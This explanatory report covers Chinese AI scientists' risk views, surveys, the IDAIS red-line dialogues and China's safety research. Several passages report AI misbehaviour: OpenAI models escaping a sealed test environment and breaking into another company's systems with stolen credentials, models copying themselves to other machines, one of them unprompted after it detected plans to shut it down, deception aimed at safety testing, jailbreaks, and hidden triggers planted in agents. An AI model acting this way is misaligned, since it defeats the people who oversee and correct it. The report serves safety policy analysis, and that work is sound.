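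Zhang Bo of Tsinghua agrees that machines smarter than people would escape control, and says that people should restrict them. He also uses "losing control" to mean that neural networks behave unpredictably, a concern someone can share without expecting any system to resist being switched off. In a 2022 speech, he used the phrase in this second sense when he said that people had expected to lose control of machines only when machines approached human intelligence, but had lost it while machines were still rudimentary. Zhang also thinks an intelligent machine can be only so obedient, since intelligence requires some freedom and initiative.

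Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, took a stricter position in a 2018 essay on strong AI for the China Computer Federation's magazine. He argued that mainstream research was not heading towards strong AI, and that serious researchers should not pursue it even if it were possible. This norm of complete abstention was easy to recommend when hardly anyone in the field was trying to build strong AI, but several leading companies now say openly that superintelligence is their goal.

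Other scientists doubt that current technology leads to general AI. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* collects arguments from Chinese researchers that large language models are the wrong route to it. CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* summarizes an interview in which Song-Chun Zhu argues that China should try several routes at once, including modelling human cognition and learning from small amounts of data. He describes the race with the US as a struggle to control the narrative even more than a technological competition. People who see the race this way have little reason to sign a warning about where large language models will lead.

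This position has become harder to hold. Fortune reports that two OpenAI large language models, neither of them superintelligent, broke out of a sealed test environment, got onto the internet on their own and used stolen credentials to break into another company's systems.

Huang expects general AI around 2045 and is as attracted to it as he is afraid of it. In 2015 he wrote that a machine "superbrain" might be less narrow-minded than humanity and carry evolution further, but that nobody yet knew "whether we'll encounter angels or devils".

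### Whether the signatories speak for their colleagues

Surveys suggest that many Chinese researchers share the signatories' fears but far fewer want to stop developing strong AI. For *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) collected 1,032 valid responses to a questionnaire in mid-2021, before ChatGPT. They defined strong AI as AI that matches or surpasses people in all aspects of intelligence. Of all respondents, 68% said it would pose an existential risk to humans, and 77% said people should develop it.

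Zeng and Sun also invited 63 scholars with honours from BAAI or China's main professional societies. Their answers are the closest thing to a poll of the field's senior figures. In this group, 72% saw an existential risk from strong AI and 79% wanted it developed, so at least half must have held both views. Someone who thinks the risk is small or manageable could consistently hold both, but the survey asked only whether the risk exists, not how likely it is.

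The sample was not random, since the researchers distributed the questionnaire partly through their own contacts on WeChat. Only 29% of respondents worked in AI, and they were less convinced of the danger than the rest.

In a second survey, from April 2023, Zeng and three colleagues collected 566 anonymous answers about the pause letter within about a week of its release. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports that a third of respondents supported a pause (including those who wanted to stop all large models), 31% opposed it, and 30% thought it would have no effect. Among people who worked on large models, support fell to a little over a quarter and opposition rose to 46%. The exact percentages for this group would fit a sample of only 70 people, so they are rough.

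The same group was much keener on rules. Of the people working on large models, 81% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used to provide services to society. If Chinese developers shared a norm in 2023, it was probably that the state should regulate AI while they kept building it. Some opponents of the pause called it "just a show", and others thought large models were too overrated to worry about.

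Younger people were even less worried. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024 through online forums open only to current students. Only 17% thought AI could threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. On a six-month pause, 35% were in favour and 43% against, whereas US polls had found majority support.

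Much of the gap between 68% in 2021 and 17% in 2024 may come from differences in the questions. Zeng and Sun asked people to suppose that strong AI existed. Corvino and Li asked students how worried they were about AI as a threat to the human race, and only half of those students expected AI ever to become more intelligent than people. Tsinghua students were less likely to expect this than those at Peking University, although Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin all work at Tsinghua. The students did agree with the signatories about cooperation, and 61% rejected the idea that AI would develop safely if China and the US did not work together. The government also supports such cooperation, and Corvino and Li warn that students who had given their WeChat accounts to be paid may have answered cautiously.

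The signatures are evidence of a shared belief that very advanced AI would be dangerous, but not of a shared wish to slow down. The signatories are also very few. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both wrote the *Science* paper and signed the superintelligence statement, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* pictures them again at a 2026 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists. Collections of quotations such as *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) can show that prominent people in both countries are worried, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

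Western signatories are hardly more typical of their field than Chinese ones. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of the AI researchers surveyed worried most about an out-of-control AI threatening human existence.

The concern appears to have spread to other professions in China since these surveys. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that an expert at a leading national security think tank has warned of humans losing control over AI. In the next issue, Concordia AI describes a senior legal scholar who wants the central government to have the power to pause any AI system that poses an existential risk, much as the *Science* authors proposed.

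## The dialogues in which Chinese and Western scientists agreed red lines

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also write warnings jointly with Western scientists. In October 2023 they convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who, like Yao, has won the Turing Award. Each of the five meetings so far has ended with a joint statement. At the second, in Beijing, the participants agreed on five red lines.

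### How a dialogue works

The Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit, organises the meetings. Its founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, helped develop the first dialogue. FAR.AI, a safety research group, says in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* that the Forum was one of its projects until late 2024. Each meeting also has local partners, such as BAAI in Beijing and, in Shanghai, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. *Saad Siddiqui*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile of one of the Forum's researchers, describes IDAIS as a "Track 2" dialogue, meaning that the participants may know their governments well but do not negotiate for them.

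Most of the guests are senior computer scientists, and the rest are governance scholars, former officials and some company staff. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, a record of the first four meetings, lists 24 signatories in Beijing, 13 of them at Chinese organisations. They include Huang Tiejun, ByteDance's head of research Li Hang, and Zhipu's chief executive Zhang Peng.

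In Beijing, the participants discussed technical and policy questions for one day and finished with a statement. The next day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), from the institute that Zhang Ya-Qin founded, reports that the scientists in Venice also took their text directly to a group of policymakers. Mary Robinson, the former Irish president and one of the guests, signed it too. In London, the participants drafted and signed their statement in three days. A group that has to agree this fast will tend to choose wording that nobody strongly objects to.

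| Dialogue | Date | Main concern | Strongest demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Shut down any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Catastrophe from AGI | Five red lines |
| Venice | September 2024 | Preparing for AGI | Developers must prove safety to the authorities |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Verifiable red lines for behaviour |
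| London | April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors | Legally required tests and delayed releases |

### Oxford and the 30 per cent proposal

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, contains the meeting's statement in English and Chinese, with 19 signatories. The signatories warned that AI might pose an existential risk within decades. They wanted governments to register every model above some level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of frontier developers.

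The signatories also wanted red lines that, if crossed by an AI system, would require its operators to shut down the system and every copy of it at once. They did not specify where the lines should be or explain how anyone could shut down every copy of an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded.

The Oxford signatories asked leading developers to devote at least a third of their AI research and development to safety, and governments to fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least the same proportion. *Chinese scientists acknowledge xrisk & call for international regulatory body*, a forum post quoting a press report from that week, gives the figure as 30 per cent, which seems to be the same proposal rounded. The press report also mentions an international regulatory body, but the signatories had asked only for "an international coordination process".

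Bengio, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had also asked for a third in their research paper on extreme risks. The participants repeated the figure in Beijing, and in Venice they made it the eventual target for a set of independent research funds. The London statement does not include it. None of these texts defines what counts as safety spending. The Chinese version of the Oxford text uses *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, so a company could arguably include the cost of filtering political content.

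### The five red lines of Beijing

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five red lines, which cover self-replication and self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. Three of them limit what a system is *able* to do. This standard is strict because a developer could violate it with a model that had never misbehaved.

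The first red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build a new system of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance".

Copying is the easiest of these abilities to measure. Pan, Dai and colleagues tested it at Fudan University in Shanghai about a year after the Beijing meeting (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). They gave 32 language models, mainly open-weight ones, a program for running commands on a computer and told each model to replicate itself on another machine, without explaining how. The model had to get access to the machine, transfer its files, install missing software and start the copy. An attempt succeeded only if the copy ran independently and answered queries. Each model had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. The success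 rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own models could do only a few of the steps.

On a literal reading of the first red line, several systems that anyone could download had already crossed it by March 2025. Although the experimenters had told those 11 systems to copy themselves, which is a kind of human approval, the line concerns ability. A system that can copy itself on request, with no help, probably has the skills to do it unasked. In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues saw a system copy itself without instructions after it found signs, during an unrelated task, that people intended to shut it down. IDAIS has no procedure for declaring that a line has been crossed or for deciding what should happen next.

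Self-improvement is harder to judge. If a manager approves a research project and AI agents then write the code, run the experiments and train the next model, it is unclear whether this counts as human approval and assistance under the Beijing text. The Safe AI Forum and researchers from Concordia AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan, Tsinghua and several Western organisations took up this problem after a workshop with 20 participants. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear and did not define them. They proposed two thresholds and the precautions that developers should take before reaching each one.

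A laboratory reaches the first threshold when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, it should thoroughly understand how its systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that misuse its computers. It reaches the second threshold when agents could rapidly develop catastrophic abilities, such as designing weapons that kill tens of millions of people, using little computing power and with help from only a handful of people. Before then, developers should be ready to report new dangers to their home governments and have security good enough to stop spies and AI systems from stealing the software.

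Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds, which are not binding, as "communication tools, not triggers for action". The approach is also much more permissive than the red line it came from. The scientists in Beijing wanted to prohibit systems that could improve themselves without human help, whereas Clymer and colleagues treat largely automated AI research as a real possibility and ask developers to prepare for it.

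The red line on power seeking is the hardest to measure. Under it, no system should act to increase its power and influence "unduly", but the text does not specify how much is undue. An agent that buys extra computing time to finish a job might be doing what its owner wants or taking more than it needs. To turn this line into a test, researchers would first have to agree which resources a system may acquire for a given task.

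A system crosses the weapons line if it substantially increases people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or if it violates the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers can test the first condition by comparing people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. They can't safely ask either group to build a weapon, so they use substitutes such as laboratory protocols. Participants in the London dialogue reported that controlled studies had found that AI gave people a substantial advantage on virology protocols. Someone still has to decide how large an advantage crosses the line. The treaty condition is odd because those treaties bind states, not AI systems.

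Testers can also measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks fairly well, by running it on a practice network and seeing how far it gets. To cross the line, a system must be able to carry out on its own an attack that causes "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", though the text gives no figure for the losses. The OpenAI models that used stolen credentials to break into another company's systems came close to this line and may have crossed it, depending on how one counts the damage.

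The last line is that no system should be able to *consistently* mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four. Tests of the other lines depend on this one. Researchers can catch some kinds of deception in staged experiments, but a model that recognises the experiment may still pass. Yao and his co-authors raised this problem in *Science*.

The Beijing participants also proposed a way to enforce the lines, though they had no power to put it in place. Governments would require developers to register large models and training runs, and developers would have to demonstrate that their systems would not cross a line. Countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found that their rules fell short.

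### Venice's three proposals

In Venice the participants turned this outline into a more detailed plan. Gardels printed their three recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

The first proposal, on emergency preparedness, was for countries to set up an international body to bring their AI safety authorities together. The body would get each country to adopt, at a minimum, model registration, disclosure, and "tripwires", which set off a response when a model shows a worrying ability. It would also oversee plans for serious incidents, and over time it could set standards and check that countries enforced them. The news site Futurism complained that the plan did not specify whether the body would belong to the United Nations and was vague about how the risks would arise.

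The second proposal was safety assurance, which would require developers to prove to their own governments that a system would not cross red lines like those agreed in Beijing. How much proof they needed would depend on "early-warning thresholds" set below the red lines. A model under the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, as engineers do in other dangerous industries, and a government could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or release. After release, developers would keep monitoring the system, with automatic checks that could shut it down if it operated in conditions it was not designed for. The participants also suggested giving AI engineers a personal legal duty to the public, like that of doctors.

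The third proposal was research on verification, which would let one country check another's claims about its AI without seeing commercial or military secrets. Possible methods include outside audits, tamper-proof software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. Scientists can do more about this proposal themselves than about the other two. It is also necessary for the other two, since neither country would have much reason to accept the other's safety tests on trust.

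### Deception in Shanghai, attackers in London

By July 2025 the participants thought one of the dangers had arrived. They wrote in their Shanghai statement that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes that earlier IDAIS statements had described the risks as largely in the future. Concordia is not neutral here, since its head, Brian Tse, signed the statement.

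The Shanghai signatories asked for safety testing by developers, research into systems that are safe by design, and verifiable global red lines. Unlike the Beijing red lines, these are limited to actions that AI must never take. A company that builds a system able to copy itself without help breaks the Beijing line, but it complies with a Shanghai line as long as the system never does so. The change may be realistic, given the Fudan results, but it makes safety depend on the company's safeguards never failing.

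In London in April 2026, the scientists changed the subject again, to AI-enabled attacks by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the text in both languages. The signatories warned that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, because frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They thought the biological danger was following more slowly. They mentioned loss of control only near the end, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead".

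The London proposals are also the most practical of the five sets. Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and write these into a legal agreement because voluntary promises are not enough. Verified defenders would get early access to a new model so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. The signatories considered delaying release especially important for open-weight models. They also wanted developers of such models to remove dangerous biological material from the training data, and governments to require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders.

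A delay of this kind is restraint, even if it lasts only a few weeks. The subject discussed in London may also be easier for the US and Chinese governments to accept, because the threat comes from a third party and neither government has to admit that its own companies are building something dangerous. The drawback is that less of the text is about controlling the systems themselves.

The English version of the London statement puts the stakes at trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the official Chinese translation puts them at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference is probably a slip in a hurried text, but a government that relied on either set of figures would want to know which set the scientists had agreed on.

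### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

IDAIS statements come from a few dozen people. In September 2025, two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched a much broader appeal during the UN General Assembly. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan signed. The campaign's page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, also lists more than 90 organisations, including BAAI, Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) and Zeng's Beijing safety institute. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security signed as individuals, but neither company did. Zhipu therefore seems to be the only leading developer in either country that signed as an organisation. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, had also signed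 the Venice statement.

Signing the call did not commit Zhipu to any particular limit, because the campaign gives examples of red lines but does not endorse specific ones. One example, which it credits to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, would prohibit systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without human authorisation. This is a looser version of Beijing's first red line. It drops the requirement of human assistance, so a system could do all the work itself once somebody had authorised it.

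The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on a follow-up meeting, names seven areas that need red lines, including loss of control, biological weapons and autonomous weapons. It adds that the participants did not fully agree on the specific lines under discussion. People from many countries can thus agree much more easily on which subjects need a limit than on what the limit should be. By early December 2026, less than a month before the call's deadline, governments had announced no agreement of the kind it demands.

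### Whether the statements changed anything

Fewer than 60 different people signed the first four IDAIS statements, and six of them signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two organisers, Heide and FAR.AI's Adam Gleave. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Tencent, OpenAI or Google signed any of them. Most participants were already worried about AI risks before they attended, so their agreement is weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

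Like the earlier warnings, the statements do not bind any laboratory. No organisation checks whether the signatories' employers respect the red lines. The Venice signatories wanted an international body to do this, but governments have not created one.

The organisers would reply that this is the wrong standard. In Safe AI Forum's *Our mission*, the stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risks through "shared understanding and collaboration among key global actors", which is about ideas and relationships. On the day of the Oxford release, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, argued that such meetings are a promising way to reduce large-scale risks, though they also warned that dialogues could have harmful results. Gardels compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards.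 He credits them with influence on several treaties, including the partial ban on nuclear tests. (Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting.)

This is a reasonable defence, because scientists often work out ideas years before governments need them. One weakness in the comparison with Pugwash is that governments owned the nuclear weapons and could agree to limit them, whereas companies build most frontier AI. Gardels himself complains that the most ambitious and least cautious of these companies now set the pace. Trust among scientists may not be enough either. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong), a Tsinghua scholar asks whether safety should rest on unproven goodwill or on mechanisms that make deception harder and more costly.

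The clearest effects are on research. The Beijing red line on self-improvement led directly to the workshop and paper by Clymer and colleagues. Pan and colleagues presented their experiment as a test of a widely recognised red line, and Pan later signed the Shanghai statement. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines for self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, deception, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. These red lines resemble the Beijing list, and researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement. But Concordia traces the framework to Zhou Bowen's idea that safety and capability should advance together, so it is uncertain how much IDAIS influenced it.

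There is little evidence that the dialogues affected policy. The organisers reported that Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm in Beijing, but did not name the officials or anything they promised. A press report reposted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described the officials' presence as a sign of tacit endorsement, but attendance is weak evidence of that. It is a better sign that two people from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, signed in Shanghai, one of them the director of its AI institute. Yet when CAICT and its industry alliance issued a new version of their safety commitments for Chinese companies that same week, the text mentioned risks in "frontier fields" without defining them, according to Concordia AI. The companies' commitments were therefore far less specific than the statement the CAICT signatories had just signed.

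## China's AI safety research groups and what they study

Chinese scientists published about six papers a month on frontier AI safety in the months before the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023, and 57 in April 2026.

Both figures come from Concordia AI's surveys of the field. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) contains the early ones, and EconoTimes summarises those from the survey's July 2026 edition.

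| Period | Papers per month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months to autumn 2023 | 6 on average | 13, under a looser rule |
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | – |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The last two rows are single months, which can swing with conference deadlines, but the growth is too large for that to explain it.

### What the count includes

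For the 2024 edition, Concordia collected papers and preprints on frontier models to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It defined frontier models as large general-purpose models and AI built for scientific research. It counted a research group as key if one of its researchers was among a paper's last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three papers.

The number of groups depends heavily on this rule. Concordia's list shrank from 13 groups to 11 between October 2023 and May 2024, while the number of papers was rising fast, because Concordia raised its threshold and dropped five groups that no longer met it. If the threshold then stayed the same, more groups would meet it because researchers were publishing more. The rise from 11 groups to 28 therefore adds little information beyond the paper counts.

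Concordia acknowledges that its focus on frontier models excludes many safety papers about smaller ones. It also left out work on autonomous weapons and on protecting a model's parameters from theft. Counts of papers also miss unpublished company tests, such as those DeepSeek reportedly runs.

The count is generous in other respects. It includes watermarking and deepfake detection, which help a government police online content at least as much as they help prevent a catastrophe. Some of the groups counted as Chinese are also partly American. One of the 11 in 2024 belonged to Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia, and ByteDance's safety papers came from researchers based in the US.

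Concordia also tried to judge quality. In eight of the 11 groups, at least one senior safety author had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or ranked in the top 2% of their field by citations. These distinctions mostly reflect earlier work on other subjects, so they show that capable people have moved into safety but not that the safety papers are good.

### Comparisons and co-authors abroad

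Safety is still a very small part of Chinese AI research. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* reports that 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024. Any four of them therefore published more than 200 in total, while the whole country was producing about 15 frontier safety papers a month, or 180 a year. Nobody seems to have applied Concordia's rules to American or European papers, so it isn't possible to say whether China produces more of this research than the US or Europe.

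Data on joint authorship are just as thin. According to Times Higher Education, China has become the strongest AI research partner of the US, the UK and the EU, while relying less on any of them than they do on it. That covers all AI research. For safety there are only examples:

- The contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, alongside people from Berkeley, Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute in London.
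- Duan Yawen, who manages Concordia's safety research and co-wrote the paper on minimum precautions for automated AI research, is also an author of an index of the safety features of AI agents, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* notes.
- Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a 2025 report on global AI safety governance with around 40 contributors, according to Concordia AI.
- Staff of Ant Group, Baidu and Tencent worked with staff of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two standards for testing the security of generative AI, published in April 2024. Some of them wrote the text and others reviewed it.

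Two of the four are Concordia's own people. Its publications naturally mention their work, so the list may exaggerate their importance. Still, joint writing about extreme risks seems to depend on a small number of people who know both communities well, and it would suffer if a few of them stopped.

### The main groups

Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authors roughly one in ten of the papers, which probably makes it the most productive group. One of its better experiments is PACEbench, a test of hacking ability that it built with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The researchers thought existing tests were too easy and artificial. In PACEbench, a model is given several machines without being told which have flaws. It may have to break into one machine to reach the next, and sometimes it has to deal with real defensive software.

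The researchers tested seven frontier models on PACEbench. Concordia AI reports that the models solved some simple tasks with a single flaw, did much worse on networks of several machines, and never got past real defences such as a web application firewall (a filter that blocks suspicious traffic to a website). The researchers concluded in late 2025 that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. The break-in by OpenAI's models came less than a year later. The test may have been sound, but results of this kind go out of date within months, so laboratories have to keep repeating such tests.

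At Peking University, Yang Yaodong's alignment group studies how people can supervise a system more capable than they are, a problem that also worries Zeng. Yang has written on weak-to-strong correction, in which a weaker model learns to correct the answers of a stronger one. If this works, people could check a very capable system with the help of a smaller one they understand better. In 2024 Concordia described such attempts in China as preliminary. Peking University also led a long paper on deception by AI systems and ways to control it, to which Duan and Brian Tse of Concordia contributed.

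Other researchers at Peking University found a fault in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Ding describes how a short, innocent-looking question about paths in a tree, or a string of random characters, could make the model reason endlessly. Anyone who knew this could waste a company's computing power with a single prompt, though the harm would not be catastrophic.

Tsinghua has several safety groups, and much of their published work is about attacks on AI systems. Its statistical AI group and the security company RealAI tested whether altered images could fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. The Tsinghua group also studied how to jailbreak teams of AI agents, meaning how to use prompts to get around their safety training. In 2026, Tsinghua researchers and Ant Group published a five-layer security scheme covering the whole life cycle of OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on a user's own computer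 and spread very quickly in China that winter. Andrew Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute seems to matter more for bringing people together than for experiments. For example, it helped host the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai.

Zeng's institute, Beijing-AISI, also worked on OpenClaw and released a tool for auditing its security. The Beijing city government set up the institute in September 2024, two months after Shanghai's government created a similar body. Concordia AI found no news of any activity by the Shanghai body in the rest of that year.

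Fudan University is best known for finding that some widely available models can copy themselves to other machines without help. Its language-processing group, which studies more everyday failures, has built a set of tests for models that use outside tools, where a mistake can do damage beyond a bad answer. The group has also tried to get agents to follow social norms through a process modelled on evolution.

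### How far the agenda matches Western work

Chinese safety researchers mostly work on problems familiar to Western researchers. Several groups have studied unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. The Center for AI Safety, the American nonprofit behind the one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk, listed a ByteDance paper on unlearning among the best safety papers of 2023. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) records that by early 2025 Chinese researchers were also writing about "superalignment", a term OpenAI popularised for the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people.

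Some of the resemblance comes from how Concordia counts papers. It sorts them into alignment, robustness, monitoring and systemic safety, categories adapted from the work of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Because these categories come from American research, they pick out Chinese work on the same topics. A researcher who started with the Chinese term *anquan* (safety or security) and counted everything that Chinese authors file under it would find far more work about content and data.

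Even so, Chinese and American research overlaps, most of all in robustness, where both communities want models to withstand attack. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat planted hidden triggers in shopping agents and tool-using agents and had substantial success in making them misbehave. Concordia AI later reported that reasoning models that handle images as well as text are more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

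Most Chinese evaluations in 2023 looked for toxic language, bias and forbidden content, and tests for dangerous abilities came later. By the spring of 2024, Shanghai AI Laboratory had a benchmark called SALAD-Bench with more than 200 questions on topics such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical harm. Tianjin University had one that tested for power-seeking, which was also among the red lines that scientists had just agreed on in Beijing. *AI Safety in China #23* describes more recent papers on making protein-design models safe and measuring the risk that agents will replicate themselves.

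The Chinese tests also cover things that Western ones don't. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark checks a model for ordinary harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, which runs such tests itself, found that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods, but that foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions while Chinese ones mostly check whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

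Concordia found far less Chinese research in 2024 on interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model, than on other safety topics, partly because much of the interpretability work used models too small to be included in its count. One exception was a second Peking University group, which could read "belief statuses" from a language model's internal activity and took this as a sign that the model can represent what someone believes. Another was work led by Ma Yi in Hong Kong on a model whose every step would have a mathematical explanation.

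It is unclear whether this has changed. A 2026 briefing by Concordia AI includes Chinese papers on mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's behaviour to specific internal components. There are probably more such papers than in 2024, since the total number of safety papers has nearly quadrupled, but interpretability could still be the smallest part of the field. The gap matters for the red line on deception, because looking inside a model is one of the few ways to detect that it behaves well only during tests.

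### CAICT's safety benchmark

University researchers choose what to study, while CAICT's research choices are closer to the state's and have moved towards frontier risk more slowly. In April 2024, CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark, which tests whether a model produces forbidden or harmful content, whether it withstands deliberate attacks, and whether applications built on it are safe.

During 2025 the published results narrowed to hallucinations (made-up answers) and the security of coding models. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that all fifteen models tested for hallucinations had a rate above 10%.

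The coding tests produced more alarming results. CAICT examined 15 open-source models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". The tests included:

- **Writing code from a description.** People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. Against the more advanced ways of phrasing a malicious request, the models refused less than 40% of the time.
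- **Rewriting existing code.** The models resisted malicious requests in 53.7% of cases.

CAICT did not name the models behind most of its ratings. Eleven of the fifteen models were rated medium or high, and only six of the fifteen came from companies other than Alibaba, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high. Users had no way to learn which ones, even though anyone could download all of them.

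CAICT's other findings show how much the word *anquan* can cover. CAICT tested DeepSeek's R1 with Ant Group and found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on "sensitive categories", which CAICT called a new type of content security risk. It also found that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced three times as much harmful content when testers tried to provoke it. A Western safety researcher would want to know about the second result but might not consider the first a safety problem.

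In February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark. It added tests for frontier safety, including deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for agents and for sectors such as energy, finance and transport. On paper, these additions bring the benchmark much closer to the IDAIS red lines and to what Western safety institutes test.

The actual testing has not caught up. CAICT's first results of 2026 covered agents that run on personal devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests that CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of version 2.0, and Concordia could not tell when the rest would follow. CAICT gives loss of control a medium-to-low priority, so tests for it may come later. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators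 target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes another state-led benchmark that was under way by July. It also addresses nearer-term concerns, such as data leaks and hallucinations.

Companies also decide whether to take part. According to Ding, CAICT invited them to register for the 2026 tests and would then issue certificates and publicise the results. Developers that do well get a certificate to show their customers, which makes this a sensible way to get the industry used to testing. But it is a poor way to find the country's most dangerous model, because a developer that expects a bad result can stay away.

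### Money, staff and authority

No published figure shows how much China spends on AI safety research. The nearest is an estimate, cited by EconoTimes, that Chinese charities received goods and money worth 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion (about $2 billion) went to scientific research. The estimate has no separate figure for AI safety. Universities and state laboratories do most of the AI safety research, so their ordinary budgets presumably pay for most of it.

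Commercial spending on AI safety in China goes mainly to compliance. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a market of vendors who help companies get their products onto the government's list of approved AI services, which includes more than 6,000 companies. Some vendors call themselves safety firms and offer much more than help with paperwork. But a client that only needs regulatory approval has little reason to pay for tests of whether its model would deceive its developers.

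The available staff figures are small. CMLKevin and Sun roughly estimate that each company has at most ten safety staff, which would mean no more than 90 across nine leading developers. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that ByteDance's research unit, Seed, set up an Alignment & Preparedness team in October 2026 and began a worldwide search for ten researchers. If the estimate is right, those ten hires would match or exceed the whole safety staff of a typical rival.

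Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reports a claim that Seed is the first frontier laboratory in China to have a department for these risks. Whether this is true depends on what counts as such a department, since CMLKevin and Sun write about alignment and safety departments at each laboratory. Concordia was about to add seven people in the spring of 2026, a noticeable expansion in a field this small.

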